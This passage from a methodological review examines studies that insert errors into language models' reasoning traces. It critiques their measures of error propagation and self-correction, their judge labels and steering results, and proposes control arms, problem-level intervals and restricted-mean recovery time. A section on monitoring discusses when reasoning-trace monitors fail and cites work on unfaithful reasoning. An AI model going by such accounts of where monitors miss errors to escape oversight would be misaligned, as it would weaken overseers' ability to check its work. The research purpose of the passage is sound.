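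On tasks about logical expressions and counting, numerical changes did slightly less harm than verbal ones. Jia and Mu describe the numerical changes in these tasks as off-topic noise. If so, following the altered step might not have changed the answer, so a right answer is weak evidence that the model recovered.

Jia and Mu emphasise a different result, from a regression fitted to 28,584 continuations. They attribute 98.8% of the explained deviance (the improvement in fit) to difficulty and 0.8% to the type of change. But the highest of their four difficulty levels contains only numerical changes to multistep arithmetic, so the effect of this especially harmful combination is counted as an effect of difficulty. Multistep arithmetic is also an odd choice for the hardest level, because with verbal changes it has the third-lowest error propagation of the 18 BIG-Bench Hard tasks they list. When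 they treat BIG-Bench Hard as a single level, difficulty still accounts for 97.1%. These percentages are shares of the explained deviance, which is only roughly 11% of the total, judging from the published rates.

Comparisons that hold the type of change fixed are better evidence that difficulty matters. Each of the five verbal changes led to more wrong answers on BIG-Bench Hard than on MMLU, by 13 to 24 points. Within MMLU, error propagation ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in global facts. The size of a numerical error hardly mattered. Adding 1 to a number did about as much harm as doubling it, although neither produces errors as glaring as adding 101, as Yee and colleagues did.

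### Lucky guesses on hard questions

A model that answers wrongly after an alteration may not have followed the altered step. On hard multiple-choice questions, some of its original right answers were probably lucky guesses, and if it guesses again, it will often be wrong regardless of what the experimenter inserts.

This could explain much of the difference within MMLU. Gemma answers 36% of the college mathematics questions correctly. Suppose it knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest among four options. Then

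k + (1 − k)/4 = 0.36

so k is 0.147, and lucky guesses make up 0.213 of the 0.36, or 59% of the right answers. If the model guessed afresh on those questions, three-quarters of the guesses would be wrong, and 59% × 0.75 = 44% of the continuations would count as error propagation without any influence from the altered step. The observed rate is 52.2%. For high-school psychology, where accuracy is 93%, the same calculation gives 2%, compared with an observed 7.5%.

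This is an extreme case, because the steps before the cut would often lead the model back to the same option. A resampling control would show how often that happens, but Jia and Mu don't report one. They do show that continuations with wrong answers repeat more of the inserted wording than those that bypass the step. On MMLU, however, the wrong-answer continuations repeat only 3.8% of the distinctive tokens, compared with 1.9% for those that bypass the step, so the evidence that the model used the step is weak.

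### Position in the solution

For Gemma, error propagation falls from 33.5% after an early alteration to 27.4% after a middle one and 22.5% after a late one. Bypass rises from 37.2% to 53.9% from early to late alterations. Late alterations may therefore do less harm because the model no longer depends on the altered step, rather than because it is better at repairing it.

*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) also tests corrupted steps in correctly solved problems and cuts the trace after them. In its experiments, tokens beyond 70% to 85% of the chain had little effect on the answer, or even a negative one.

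Error propagation is also higher when more steps are left, at 19.7% with one or two and 41.0% with nine or more. Among continuations with three or four steps left, the decline with position disappears, and the rates are 29.4%, 23.1% and 30.6% from early to late. Jia and Mu attribute the high last figure to short solutions on hard tasks. Their data support the hard-task part, since BIG-Bench Hard accounts for most of the increase, but the solutions are long, because a solution with three or four steps left at the three-quarter mark must have about 12 to 16 steps in total.

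### Llama and the distilled reasoning model

Llama shows the same contrast between GSM8K and multistep arithmetic, with error propagation under numerical changes rising from about 12% to about 78%. When a verbal change on GSM8K made a step give a wrong number as the answer, Llama had an unusual response, writing nothing further in 97.7% of cases. Jia and Mu label these empty continuations as error propagation but leave them out of their main results, because stopping at once differs from continuing to reason from a false step.

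R1-Distill-Qwen-7B has much lower error propagation than the other two models, which Jia and Mu attribute to training that taught it to check its own work. However, they altered only the numbered solution that this model writes after its reasoning, not the reasoning itself. If the reasoning remained in the prefix, the model could take the right numbers from there, which could also explain the lower error propagation.

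The sample was also smaller and more selective, with 1,603 continuations of solutions that had at least four steps. This probably helps explain why the model's rate is lowest on MMLU, even though its accuracy is higher there than on GSM8K. Its 38.5% accuracy on GSM8K is far below the roughly 85% in public results, and Jia and Mu attribute the gap to greedy decoding.

### Judging whether a model corrected itself

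Someone has to read the continuation to tell bypass from self-correction. Jia and Mu began with keywords such as "wait" and "actually", but some of the inserted text also contained these words. They then gave the ambiguous cases to Claude Haiku, a small model from Anthropic.

A typical hard case is a continuation that reads "20 − 12 = 8" after the false step "4 × 3 = 14". The model used the correct product, 12, but didn't mention the error. The judge's prompt classifies this as self-correction, but it is a bypass by Jia and Mu's own definition.

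Jia and Mu tried four wordings of the judge's prompt on the 15,336 continuations that hadn't been labeled as error propagation. The share labeled as bypasses ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%. They didn't resubmit the continuations already labeled as error propagation, so the number of those necessarily stayed the same. That stability isn't evidence that the error-propagation label is reliable.

The human check is more informative. Two people labelled 500 of Gemma's continuations without seeing the original labels. They agreed with each other on 97.4% of them, and always agreed on which ones were error propagation. Their consensus matched the original three-way label in only 76.0% of cases. Of the 119 continuations originally labelled self-correction, they judged 86 to be bypasses.

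The strictest definition of correction, which produced the 89.2%, came closest to the human labels, with 84% agreement. Under that definition, at most about 11% of the right answers, or 8% of all continuations, involved self-correction, compared with Jia and Mu's main figure of 26.9%. Many of the bypasses are also weak evidence of how the model handles errors. In a typical disputed case, the inserted step named the correct option or one that didn't exist, so following it couldn't have led to a different wrong option.

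The annotators also found scoring errors on BIG-Bench Hard. Of 35 continuations that the software had counted as error propagation, 14 had reached the right answer. The annotators found four more such errors in a random sample. In 15 of these 18 cases, the software had taken a stray letter "A" as the answer, and in the other three it had found no answer.

If 40% of the propagated errors on BIG-Bench Hard are scoring mistakes, the true rate is about 24.5%, only slightly higher than the 22.3% on MMLU. In the random sample, the annotators found error propagation in 6 of 25 continuations on BIG-Bench Hard, 4 of 27 on MMLU and none of 8 on GSM8K. These samples are too small to establish a difference between the two harder benchmarks. The 64.5% rate on multistep arithmetic is more reliable because the answers are whole numbers that the software can compare directly.

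Other studies of reasoning traces have the same labelling problem. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) applied three classifiers to 10,276 traces in which a hint had changed the model's answer. Depending on the classifier, 69.7%, 74.4% or 82.6% of the traces acknowledged the hint. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of 12 models under one classifier and seventh under another. Yee and colleagues labelled their continuations by hand because they couldn't get a language model to do it accurately.

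### Reading and changing the behaviour

A model's activations might show whether it used a step, without anyone interpreting the text. Jia and Mu trained classifiers on Gemma's activations around the altered step. With the keyword-based labels, the classifiers were 99.9% accurate, but they had mostly learned to recognise the kind of alteration. Accuracy fell to 75.0% with the judge's labels. Against human labels, a classifier for bypass was 66.7% accurate, compared with 60.6% for always answering "bypass".

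They then tried to steer Gemma's behaviour by adding a direction from such a classifier to its activations. None of 726 bypass trials switched to a wrong answer, and 94% of the error-propagation trials still ended in a wrong answer. Random directions did about as well. With eight directions combined at the strongest setting, 14 of 57 propagated errors disappeared.

Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, similarly found that errors in unaltered traces were easier to detect from activations than to correct. Their classifiers predicted whether a trace had reached a wrong answer, with AUCs from 0.67 to 0.98 in nine models of up to 72 billion parameters. They tried steering, selecting the most promising of several traces, asking for a revision, and copying activations from correct traces in models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. They conclude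 that none of these methods repairs the reasoning. The largest gain from editing activations, from 33% to 47%, is consistent with an increase from 5 to 7 correct answers out of 15.

Steering did improve recovery for Phan and colleagues. They computed the difference in a model's average activations between correct answers that followed faulty reasoning and correct answers that followed sound reasoning. Adding this difference raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy after an inserted error from 77% to nearly 90%, and subtracting it lowered accuracy to just above 50%. The direction is associated with words such as "Nope" in that model and "Wait" in a larger one, so it may make the model check its work more often. Jia and Mu's direction separates wrong answers from right ones, so it may help predict whether an answer is correct without prompting the model to check it. The models and tasks also differed, so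 the null result on Gemma doesn't show that steering can't improve recovery.

### The case against monitoring

Jia and Mu are pessimistic about safety monitors that read a model's reasoning. They argue that the trace carries no signal on easy tasks, because the model ignores it, and that on hard tasks the model follows errors in the trace before a monitor can step in.

The experiment doesn't fully support the argument about easy tasks. A model that ignores someone else's false step may still write steps that show how it solved the problem, and Jia and Mu accept that their test can't decide this. The argument about hard tasks assumes that the monitor has to interrupt the reasoning. A monitor that can read the complete trace before anyone acts on the answer could catch an error that runs through it. If an agent acts while it reasons, the monitor has less time to catch the error.

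Jia and Mu tested no model above 9 billion parameters, but there is some evidence of a similar pattern in much larger ones. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared how early the final answer could be predicted from activations and from written reasoning in DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS-120B. On MMLU, the answer could be predicted from the activations long before it could be predicted from the text. On harder science questions, it became predictable from both at about the same time in DeepSeek-R1, and the gap narrowed in GPT-OSS-120B. This supports the idea that traces matter more on hard questions, but the study didn't insert errors into the traces, so it doesn't show whether large models follow such errors.

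Altering a single step may also underestimate error propagation, because the rest of the trace still contradicts the error. Yee and colleagues found that GPT-4 recovered least often when the same wrong number appeared in two places.

The restriction to solved problems matters most for monitoring. It removes about a third of the questions, including all those the model got wrong by itself, which are where a monitor is most useful. In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) examined traces that people had marked as faithful or unfaithful to how the model reached its answer. In their data, 69% of the unfaithful traces ended in wrong answers. None of the simpler automatic measures did detectably better than chance on wrong answers, but a language model acting as judge had an AUC of 0.68, compared with 0.83 on right answers. Reading the trace therefore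 still helped on the kind of case that Jia and Mu left out.

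## How to measure recovery in an experiment

An experimenter can't attribute a wrong answer to an altered step without knowing how often the same model fails from the same point when the step is left unaltered. Most of the trace-editing studies don't report this baseline, so their recovery rates mix the effect of the perturbation with ordinary failures.

### Variation without a perturbation

*ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) measured how much results vary when the same test is repeated unchanged. It ran each test 30 times, using 12 models and ten reasoning strategies (procedures such as sampling several chains of thought and taking a vote) on six sets of tasks. On HotpotQA, the best strategy beat the second-best in only 77% of head-to-head runs, so running each once would fail to show the better one ahead nearly a quarter of the time.

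In nine combinations of strategy and task, scores varied about as much at temperature zero as at 0.7, and in several cases more. Potatmitis and colleagues suspect, but didn't test, that the variation at temperature zero comes from how services batch requests and from other differences in infrastructure. That would fit the rounding effects that Yuan and colleagues found.

More runs make a score more precise, but each additional run helps less. The median width of the models' 95% confidence intervals was about 5 percentage points after three runs, 3.19 after ten and 1.85 after 30. These intervals come from resampling runs on the same questions, so they leave out uncertainty about how a model would do on different questions.

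The study also divided the variance in scores on individual questions by source. Shifts that affected a whole run accounted for only about 1%. Roughly a quarter remained unexplained after allowing for the task, question, system and number of tokens, and this remainder should include a model's chance successes and failures on single questions. A recovery experiment has to measure that chance variation because it compares continuations of one trace. Potatmitis and colleagues reran whole benchmarks and left variation within problems to future work, so their figures can't replace a resampling control.

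### Problems and baseline traces

The experimenter first has the model attempt each candidate problem several times, say eight. One right answer is weak evidence that the model can reliably solve a problem, since a model that succeeds on 60% of attempts will often get a single attempt right, but will get all eight right only 1.7% of the time.

Even solving a problem in eight out of eight attempts doesn't establish a success rate of 100%. If all success rates between 0 and 1 were equally common, the problems that passed this test would have an average true rate of 90%. Li and Goyal describe their average recovery of 74.9% as a drop of 25.1 points from 100%, but that 100% comes from how they selected the questions. Their true baseline is probably high, because all 15 models had to solve each question eight times. Measuring it would take new continuations, so the attempts used for selection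 should never also serve as the baseline.

Some problems that the model solves in four to seven of eight attempts are also worth keeping and reporting separately, because a study restricted to the easiest problems may mostly include ones that the model can solve with little use of its trace.

For each problem, the experimenter then picks one correct trace at random and records its exact tokens, along with the model version, number format, hardware and sampling settings. The exact tokens are needed because converting the text back into tokens can split it differently at the cut.

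The length of this original trace is a poor baseline for measuring added length. Von Recum and colleagues compared altered traces with originals that had reached a correct answer, after discarding traces that never finished and the longest 2%. The new continuations didn't have to pass the same filter, so they could look longer on average even if the perturbation had no effect.

### Positions, strengths and checks

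The experimenter chooses where to cut the reasoning trace before seeing any results. The start of the trace should be one of the positions, since the largest of three R1-Distill-Qwen models recovered least often there but most often near the end. Cuts at 20%, 50% and 80% would cover the rest. The number of tokens before each cut also matters, because 20% of a trace can be 400 tokens for one model and 4,000 for another.

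Experimenters should test each kind of perturbation at several strengths. At a single strength, every model may pass or every model may fail, which leaves no way to compare them. Irrelevant text could be 20, 200 or 2,000 tokens long. These lengths should be the same for all models, so that wordier models don't receive longer distractions, as happened in Li and Goyal's main test. For a false step, the experimenter can vary how many times the wrong number appears.

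Someone then has to check that each false step is really false and that following it would change the answer. Problems that fail this check must be removed before sampling starts, because removing them afterwards makes it easier to choose exclusions that favour one result.

### Control arms

An arm is a group of continuations that all start from the same version of the trace. Four arms are enough for the false step in the pen problem.

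| Arm | What the model continues from | What the comparison rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | "So the pens cost 4 × 3 = 12 dollars." | Errors and length that occur anyway |
| Harmless edit | "That makes the pens 4 × 3 = 12 dollars." | The effect of unfamiliar wording |
| False step | "That makes the pens 4 × 3 = 14 dollars." | – |
| No trace | The question and an empty reasoning section | Success on problems that need no trace |

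The unaltered arm has to go through the same software as the other arms, including the cut and the restart, so that it shows the same side effects, such as the model writing more whenever it restarts a trace.

The harmless edit and the false step have the same length and differ in one number, so the difference in results between these two arms shows the effect of the error itself. The difference between the unaltered arm and the harmless-edit arm shows the effect of inserting wording the model did not write.

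Replacing step 2 with an irrelevant sentence would also remove the 12, so the experimenter can instead keep step 2 and add the sentence about the Danube after it. In the harmless arm, the experimenter can add an equally long sentence that restates the question.

In the arm without a trace, the reply must contain only the answer, because a model with an empty reasoning section can still work through the problem in its reply. If the model still gets the answer right, it didn't need the trace for that problem. A right answer in the other arms then isn't good evidence of repair, though the model may still have used the trace in those arms.

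### Sampling and scoring

Eight continuations per problem in each arm are a reasonable start. They should use the settings the developer recommends for ordinary use, because the aim is to measure how often the model recovers in practice. Greedy decoding would give only one path per prefix, so it couldn't show how likely recovery was. Von Recum et al. and Li and Goyal both sampled at a temperature of 0.6.

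All arms need the same generous token limit. Potatmitis and colleagues started with limits of 200 to 800 tokens from earlier work and raised them for newer models where necessary. DeepSeek R1 finished last of their 12 models, a surprising result that may mean the limit still cut off some of its answers. The experimenter should run the arms in random order on the same machines, so that a change in hardware or software doesn't affect only one arm.

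Each continuation gets three scores:

- **Answer.** A program compares the final answer with the correct one, and a person checks a sample. When Potatmitis and colleagues improved their prompts and answer-reading software, average scores rose but the confidence intervals stayed about as wide. Repeating a test therefore doesn't reveal a scoring error.
- **Length.** This is the number of tokens after the cut, including those in wrong and unfinished continuations. Leaving out the failures would compare different kinds of problems, because the perturbation affects which continuations fail.
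- **Behaviour.** People who don't know the arm label a sample as silent bypass, self-correction or error propagation. If a language model labels the rest, it needs checking against them, since Jia and Mu's results changed greatly with the wording of the judge's prompt. The judge should also label the harmless arm, where there is nothing to correct. Any "corrections" it finds there show how often it invents them.

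The experimenter chooses every adjustable setting using problems separate from the test problems. These settings include the judge's prompt, the distance and limit in any test of bounded divergence, and a monitor's alarm threshold, which should control false alarms per run. Someone who tries 20 thresholds on the test problems and keeps the best will usually report a better result than that threshold would give on new problems.

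### An invented experiment

Suppose an experimenter uses 100 problems and samples eight continuations per problem in each arm, or 800 per arm. The table groups the problems by how many of their eight continuations were correct.

| Number of problems | Unaltered | Harmless edit | False step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 17 | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| 10 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| 8 | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
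| **Right answers out of 800** | **760 (95%)** | **744 (93%)** | **640 (80%)** |

The perturbation lowers accuracy by 15 percentage points, from 95% to 80%. Two of these points come from the foreign wording and 13 from the error. Without the unaltered arm, the experimenter would have counted all 160 wrong answers as failures to recover, although about 40 would be expected even without the perturbation.

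The interval has to treat the problem as the unit of analysis, because eight continuations of the same trace share its difficulties and the same altered step. For problem i, the loss is

dᵢ = (right answers in the unaltered arm − right answers after the false step) / 8

This is 0 for 61 problems, 25 points for 17, 37.5 for ten, 100 for eight and −25 for four. The mean is 15 and the standard deviation s is 29.2, so

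standard error = s / √100 = 2.92

95% interval = 15 ± 1.98 × 2.92 = 9.2 to 20.8

Treating all 1,600 continuations as independent would give a standard error of 1.61 and an interval of 11.8 to 18.2. That interval is little more than half as wide, and it is too narrow because eight failures on the same problem aren't eight independent pieces of evidence. In this example, eight problems account for 64 of the 120 lost answers.

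This also affects how to spend a limited budget. With n problems and K continuations per arm, the variance of the average loss is

(V + W/K) / n

where V is the variance of the true loss between problems and W is the variance from sampling single continuations. Doubling K to 16 would lower the standard error from 2.92 to about 2.81. Doubling the number of problems instead would lower it to about 2.07 for the same number of continuations.

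Majority robustness would fall 14 points, from 96% to 82%. The two measures nearly agree here, but they can differ in other cases, so papers should report average accuracy alongside any majority score.

For length, suppose the unaltered arm contains 3.2 million tokens after the cut and the false-step arm contains 3.92 million. The continuations then average 4,000 and 4,900 tokens, so the false step adds 900 tokens, or 22.5%. If the difference has a standard deviation of 2,000 tokens across problems, its standard error is 200 tokens and the interval runs from about 500 to 1,300 tokens.

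The experimenter should calculate the percentage change in trace length from the total token counts. Averaging the percentage changes for each problem gives short traces too much influence. If one trace grows from 500 to 2,500 tokens and another shrinks from 10,000 to 8,000, the total stays the same, but the average percentage change is +190%. A few short original traces could have inflated von Recum and colleagues' averages in this way.

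Finally, suppose the model solves 30 of the problems every time with no trace, and all 30 are among the 61 that the false step didn't affect. On the other 70 problems, the number of correct answers falls from 520 to 400 out of 560, a loss of 21.4 points. The results should include both the 15-point loss on the whole set and the 21.4-point loss on the problems for which the trace may have mattered.

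### Recovery time when most runs fail

Because Or's mean recovery time covers only successful recoveries, a system that recovers only in the easiest cases can look fast. By this measure, the full controller averages 4 steps and the agent without rollback averages 9.62, so rollback seems to more than halve recovery time.

A fairer comparison includes the failures. Once the full controller has detected the misrouting, an average of 30 − 5 − 7.81, or about 17, steps of the episode remain. With recovery rates of 3% and 11%, and every failure counted as 17 steps, the averages are

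full controller: 0.03 × 4 + 0.97 × 17 = 16.6

without rollback: 0.11 × 9.62 + 0.89 × 17 = 16.2

and the order reverses. The table applies the same calculation to the other versions that faced misrouted evidence and had a recovery mechanism.

| Version | Recovery rate | Mean over recoveries | Mean with failures as 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full controller | 0.03 | 4.00 | 16.6 |
| Without rollback | 0.11 | 9.62 | 16.2 |
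| Without gain modulation | 0.19 | 4.00 | 14.5 |
| Without tool fallback | 0.00 | – | 17.0 |

The full controller and the version without gain modulation have the same published recovery time, but their times differ by two steps when failures are included.

The calculation removes the full controller's apparent advantage in speed, but the reversal doesn't establish that the agent is better off without rollback. The difference of 0.4 steps is about as large as its standard error, since it depends on roughly three recoveries in one row and 13 in the other. The 17 steps are also an assumption, because Or gives no detection delay for the version without rollback.

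### Censoring and restricted mean time

If observation ends at step 30, an agent that hasn't recovered by then might have recovered at step 35 or never. Statisticians call its recovery time censored, meaning that we know only that it is longer than the observation period. Dropping these cases makes recovery look too fast, and assigning them a made-up recovery time doesn't solve the problem.

The restricted mean time avoids both problems by asking how many steps a run spends unrecovered within a fixed horizon H. If T is the recovery time and S(t) is the probability that a run still hasn't recovered after t steps, then

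restricted mean = E[min(T, H)] = S(0) + S(1) + … + S(H − 1)

A failed run contributes H steps because it did not recover within the horizon. Counting Or's failures as 17 steps gives nearly this quantity. Some of his recoveries without rollback probably took longer than 17 steps, given their standard deviation of 7.75. These should also count as 17, which would lower the 16.2 slightly.

Consider five runs with a horizon of ten steps. One recovers after two steps and another after five, two don't recover within ten, and a power cut ends the fifth after step 4. The mean over recovered runs is 3.5. To use the interrupted run as well, the experimenter multiplies the shares of runs that stay unrecovered, counting at each recovery only the runs still under observation (the Kaplan–Meier method). S is 1 at first, 4/5 = 0.8 from step 2, and 0.8 × 2/3 = 0.53 from step 5. The restricted mean is then

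2 × 1 + 3 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.53 = 7.1 steps

This assumes that the interruption was unrelated to the run's chances of recovery, as a power cut would be. A wrong final answer violates the assumption because the run can no longer recover. If the fifth run had ended that way, it would count as ten steps, and the restricted mean would be (2 + 5 + 10 + 10 + 10)/5 = 7.4.

The same concern applies to when the clock starts. In his experiment, Or starts it at detection, so an agent whose monitor reacts late has fewer steps left to recover, and the delay isn't counted in its recovery time. This also leaves out runs in which the monitor never detects the perturbation. Starting the clock at the perturbation would give every run the same 25 steps, and the experimenter could then average min(T, 25). Detection delay is still worth reporting separately.

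The experiment must also define when a reasoning trace has recovered. One option is to cut the continuation after each step, sample eight endings from that point, and count the trace as recovered at the first step where at least seven endings are correct. Requiring two consecutive steps to meet this threshold would reduce the influence of luck. A 20-step continuation would need 160 endings, so the method may be practical only for a subset of problems. Unperturbed traces should go through the same procedure, because some of them will also fail to meet the threshold.

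### How the earlier paper defines recovery time

Or's earlier paper, *MTTR-A*, defines the measure for each agent as the average time from fault to recovery, tᵣ − t_f, and then averages across agents. A fault without a recovery has no tᵣ, so the formula omits it. This didn't affect the paper's results, because the four recovery actions account for all 200 runs (93, 42, 44 and 21). The omission became a problem when Or applied the measure to agents that usually fail.

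The definition is also unclear about when recovery time starts. The paper describes t_f as the time of detection, but then divides recovery time into detection, decision and execution. If recovery time starts at detection, it can't include the delay before detection.

The definition uses a mean, but the paper's algorithm takes the median, and the reported 6.21 seconds is a median. A median is less sensitive to a few slow human approvals, as Or reasonably argues, but his formula for the share of time spent in normal operation requires means. Averaging the four actions' medians, weighted by number of cases, gives about 6.5 seconds, which would lower the paper's bound on that share from about 8% to 3%.

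The time between faults has a similar problem. In the formula, it runs from one recovery to the next fault, but in the algorithm it runs from one fault to the next, which would include the recovery. The published time between faults and recovery time have the same spread, 2.14 seconds, which would make sense if the 6.73 seconds between faults already included the recovery. The simulated agent would then have spent nearly all its time recovering, rather than nearly half.

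### What to report

A report on recovery should state:

- the model version, number format, hardware, sampling settings and token limit
- how many attempts each problem had to pass, and how many problems each filter removed
- the positions and strengths of the perturbations, with examples of the altered text and the share that a person checked
- the number of problems and of continuations for each arm
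- accuracy in every arm, including the unaltered one, and the loss with an interval calculated across problems
- the number of tokens after the cut, and how many continuations reached the limit
- how people or a judge labelled behaviour, how well they agreed, and how many corrections they found in the harmless arm
- which thresholds the experimenter set, and on which separate problems
- the event that counts as recovery, when the clock starts, the horizon, the share recovered by then and the restricted mean time
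- which comparison was the main one before the experiment began.

The results for each problem should be available too, since they let others recalculate the intervals or choose a different horizon.

### Closed models

Much of this is impossible on a service that doesn't accept an altered trace. An outside researcher can't run the unaltered, harmless and false-step arms, or compare early and late errors inside the trace. A researcher who sees only a summary of the trace also can't tell whether the model used a step, or track its recovery step by step.

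Researchers can still run a model repeatedly, as Potatmitis and colleagues did with models including GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, although most providers offer no way to fix the random seed. They can also change the question, supply a faulty partial solution or return a false tool result, with matching control arms for each. In the pen problem, they could have a calculator return 14 and count how often the model still answers 8. But the model receives that 14 as outside information. Only the developer, or someone with special access, could test whether the model would also reject 14 in a step that reads as its own reasoning.
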